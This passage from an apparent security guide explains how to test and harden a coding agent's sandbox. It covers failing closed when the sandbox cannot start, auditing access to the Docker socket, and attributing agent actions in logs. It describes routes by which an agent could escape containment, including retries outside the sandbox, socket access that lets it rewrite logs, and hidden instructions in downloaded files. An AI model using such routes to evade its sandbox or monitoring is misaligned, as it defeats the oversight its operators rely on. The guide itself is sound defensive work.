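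The check starts with a list of the services on the machine that accept local connections. Operating systems include tools that show open network ports, Unix sockets and, on Windows, named pipes. Alice should make the list while her editor, tests and debugger are running, because many development tools open a port only while they are in use. She should also run the tools as an administrator, since an ordinary account may not see which program owns each socket.

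Even a careful list can miss services that start only on request, such as PackageKit, and a list of network ports does not include a Mac's Mach services. This is a good reason to deny connections by default, so that overlooked services stay closed, and to allow only the few that the agent needs, with a note of the reason for each. The notes make it easier to remove old exceptions, which ASD's ACSC warns can give agents more access than anyone intended.

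Next, Alice should try to connect to each blocked service, first from an ordinary terminal, where the connection should succeed, and then from inside the sandbox, where it should fail. She does not need to send a request. Without the first test, she cannot tell whether the sandbox blocked the connection or the service was not running.

Anthropic tells users to test the sandbox by asking Claude to run the commands, because commands that users type directly into Claude Code usually run outside it. If Claude offers to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry wouldn't test the sandbox.

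If the sandbox has a proxy, Alice should test connections through it as well as direct ones. She should also test in the permission mode the agent will use for real work, since Claude Code's proxy is more permissive in some modes. Updating the operating system or the agent can change the outcome, and the test is short enough to repeat after each update.

### Stopping when the sandbox cannot start

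A correct sandbox configuration gives no protection if the agent runs without the sandbox. ASD's ACSC recommends designing systems to fail safely, with agents stopping and referring uncertain situations to a person. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs without it by default, but Anthropic provides a setting that makes it exit at startup instead.

This can affect an ordinary, up-to-date machine. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs, so the sandbox won't work until the user adds an exception. A developer who copies old settings to a new laptop could easily overlook the need for this exception.

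Besides choosing the setting that makes Claude Code exit, Alice has to turn off retries outside the sandbox, remove any excluded commands and check that the optional Unix socket filter is present.

Companies can set these options for all their developers, but they should check how company settings combine with each developer's own. If an administrator requires the sandbox, that overrides the developer's setting. Lists, such as the folders that commands may read, normally include entries from both, so a developer can add to a list unless the administrator locks it.

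### Logging the use of privileged services

A log should record use of the privileged service as well as the agent's process. A broker is a good place to keep one, since it can record each request and what it did in response. Anthropic likewise recommends logging an agent's traffic at the proxy outside its sandbox.

Version 1.3.1 of the CIS Docker benchmark tells administrators to audit several of Docker's files, including `containerd.sock` and `docker.socket`. `docker.socket` is normally the systemd file that sets up Docker's socket, not the socket itself. A rule that watches a file for changes may also fail to record connections, so Alice should make a test connection and check whether it appears in the log.

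The log also has to identify the agent. The NCSC wants organizations to be able to attribute each action to a specific system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. If the agent shares Alice's account, a log that records only the account will attribute the agent's actions to her. The log must also record the process, or the agent must have its own account.

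ASD's ACSC recommends that agents have no write access to logs. On a laptop with a standard Docker daemon, an agent that reaches the socket can alter any log on the disk, including the one that recorded the connection. A copy on another machine would survive if the agent had no access to it.

People cannot read such logs line by line. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July break-in contains about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents over four and a half days. Docker's president calculates that reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take 147 hours. Grouping them into about 6,280 clusters would still leave more than 52 hours of work.

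A short list of forbidden services makes monitoring manageable because the agent should never connect to any of them. Alice can set an alert for any connection from the agent to the Docker socket, without judging whether the request looks suspicious. Refused attempts are also worth recording. They may come from a test that needs a container or from an instruction hidden in a downloaded file, and Alice can check what the agent was doing just before to find out which.
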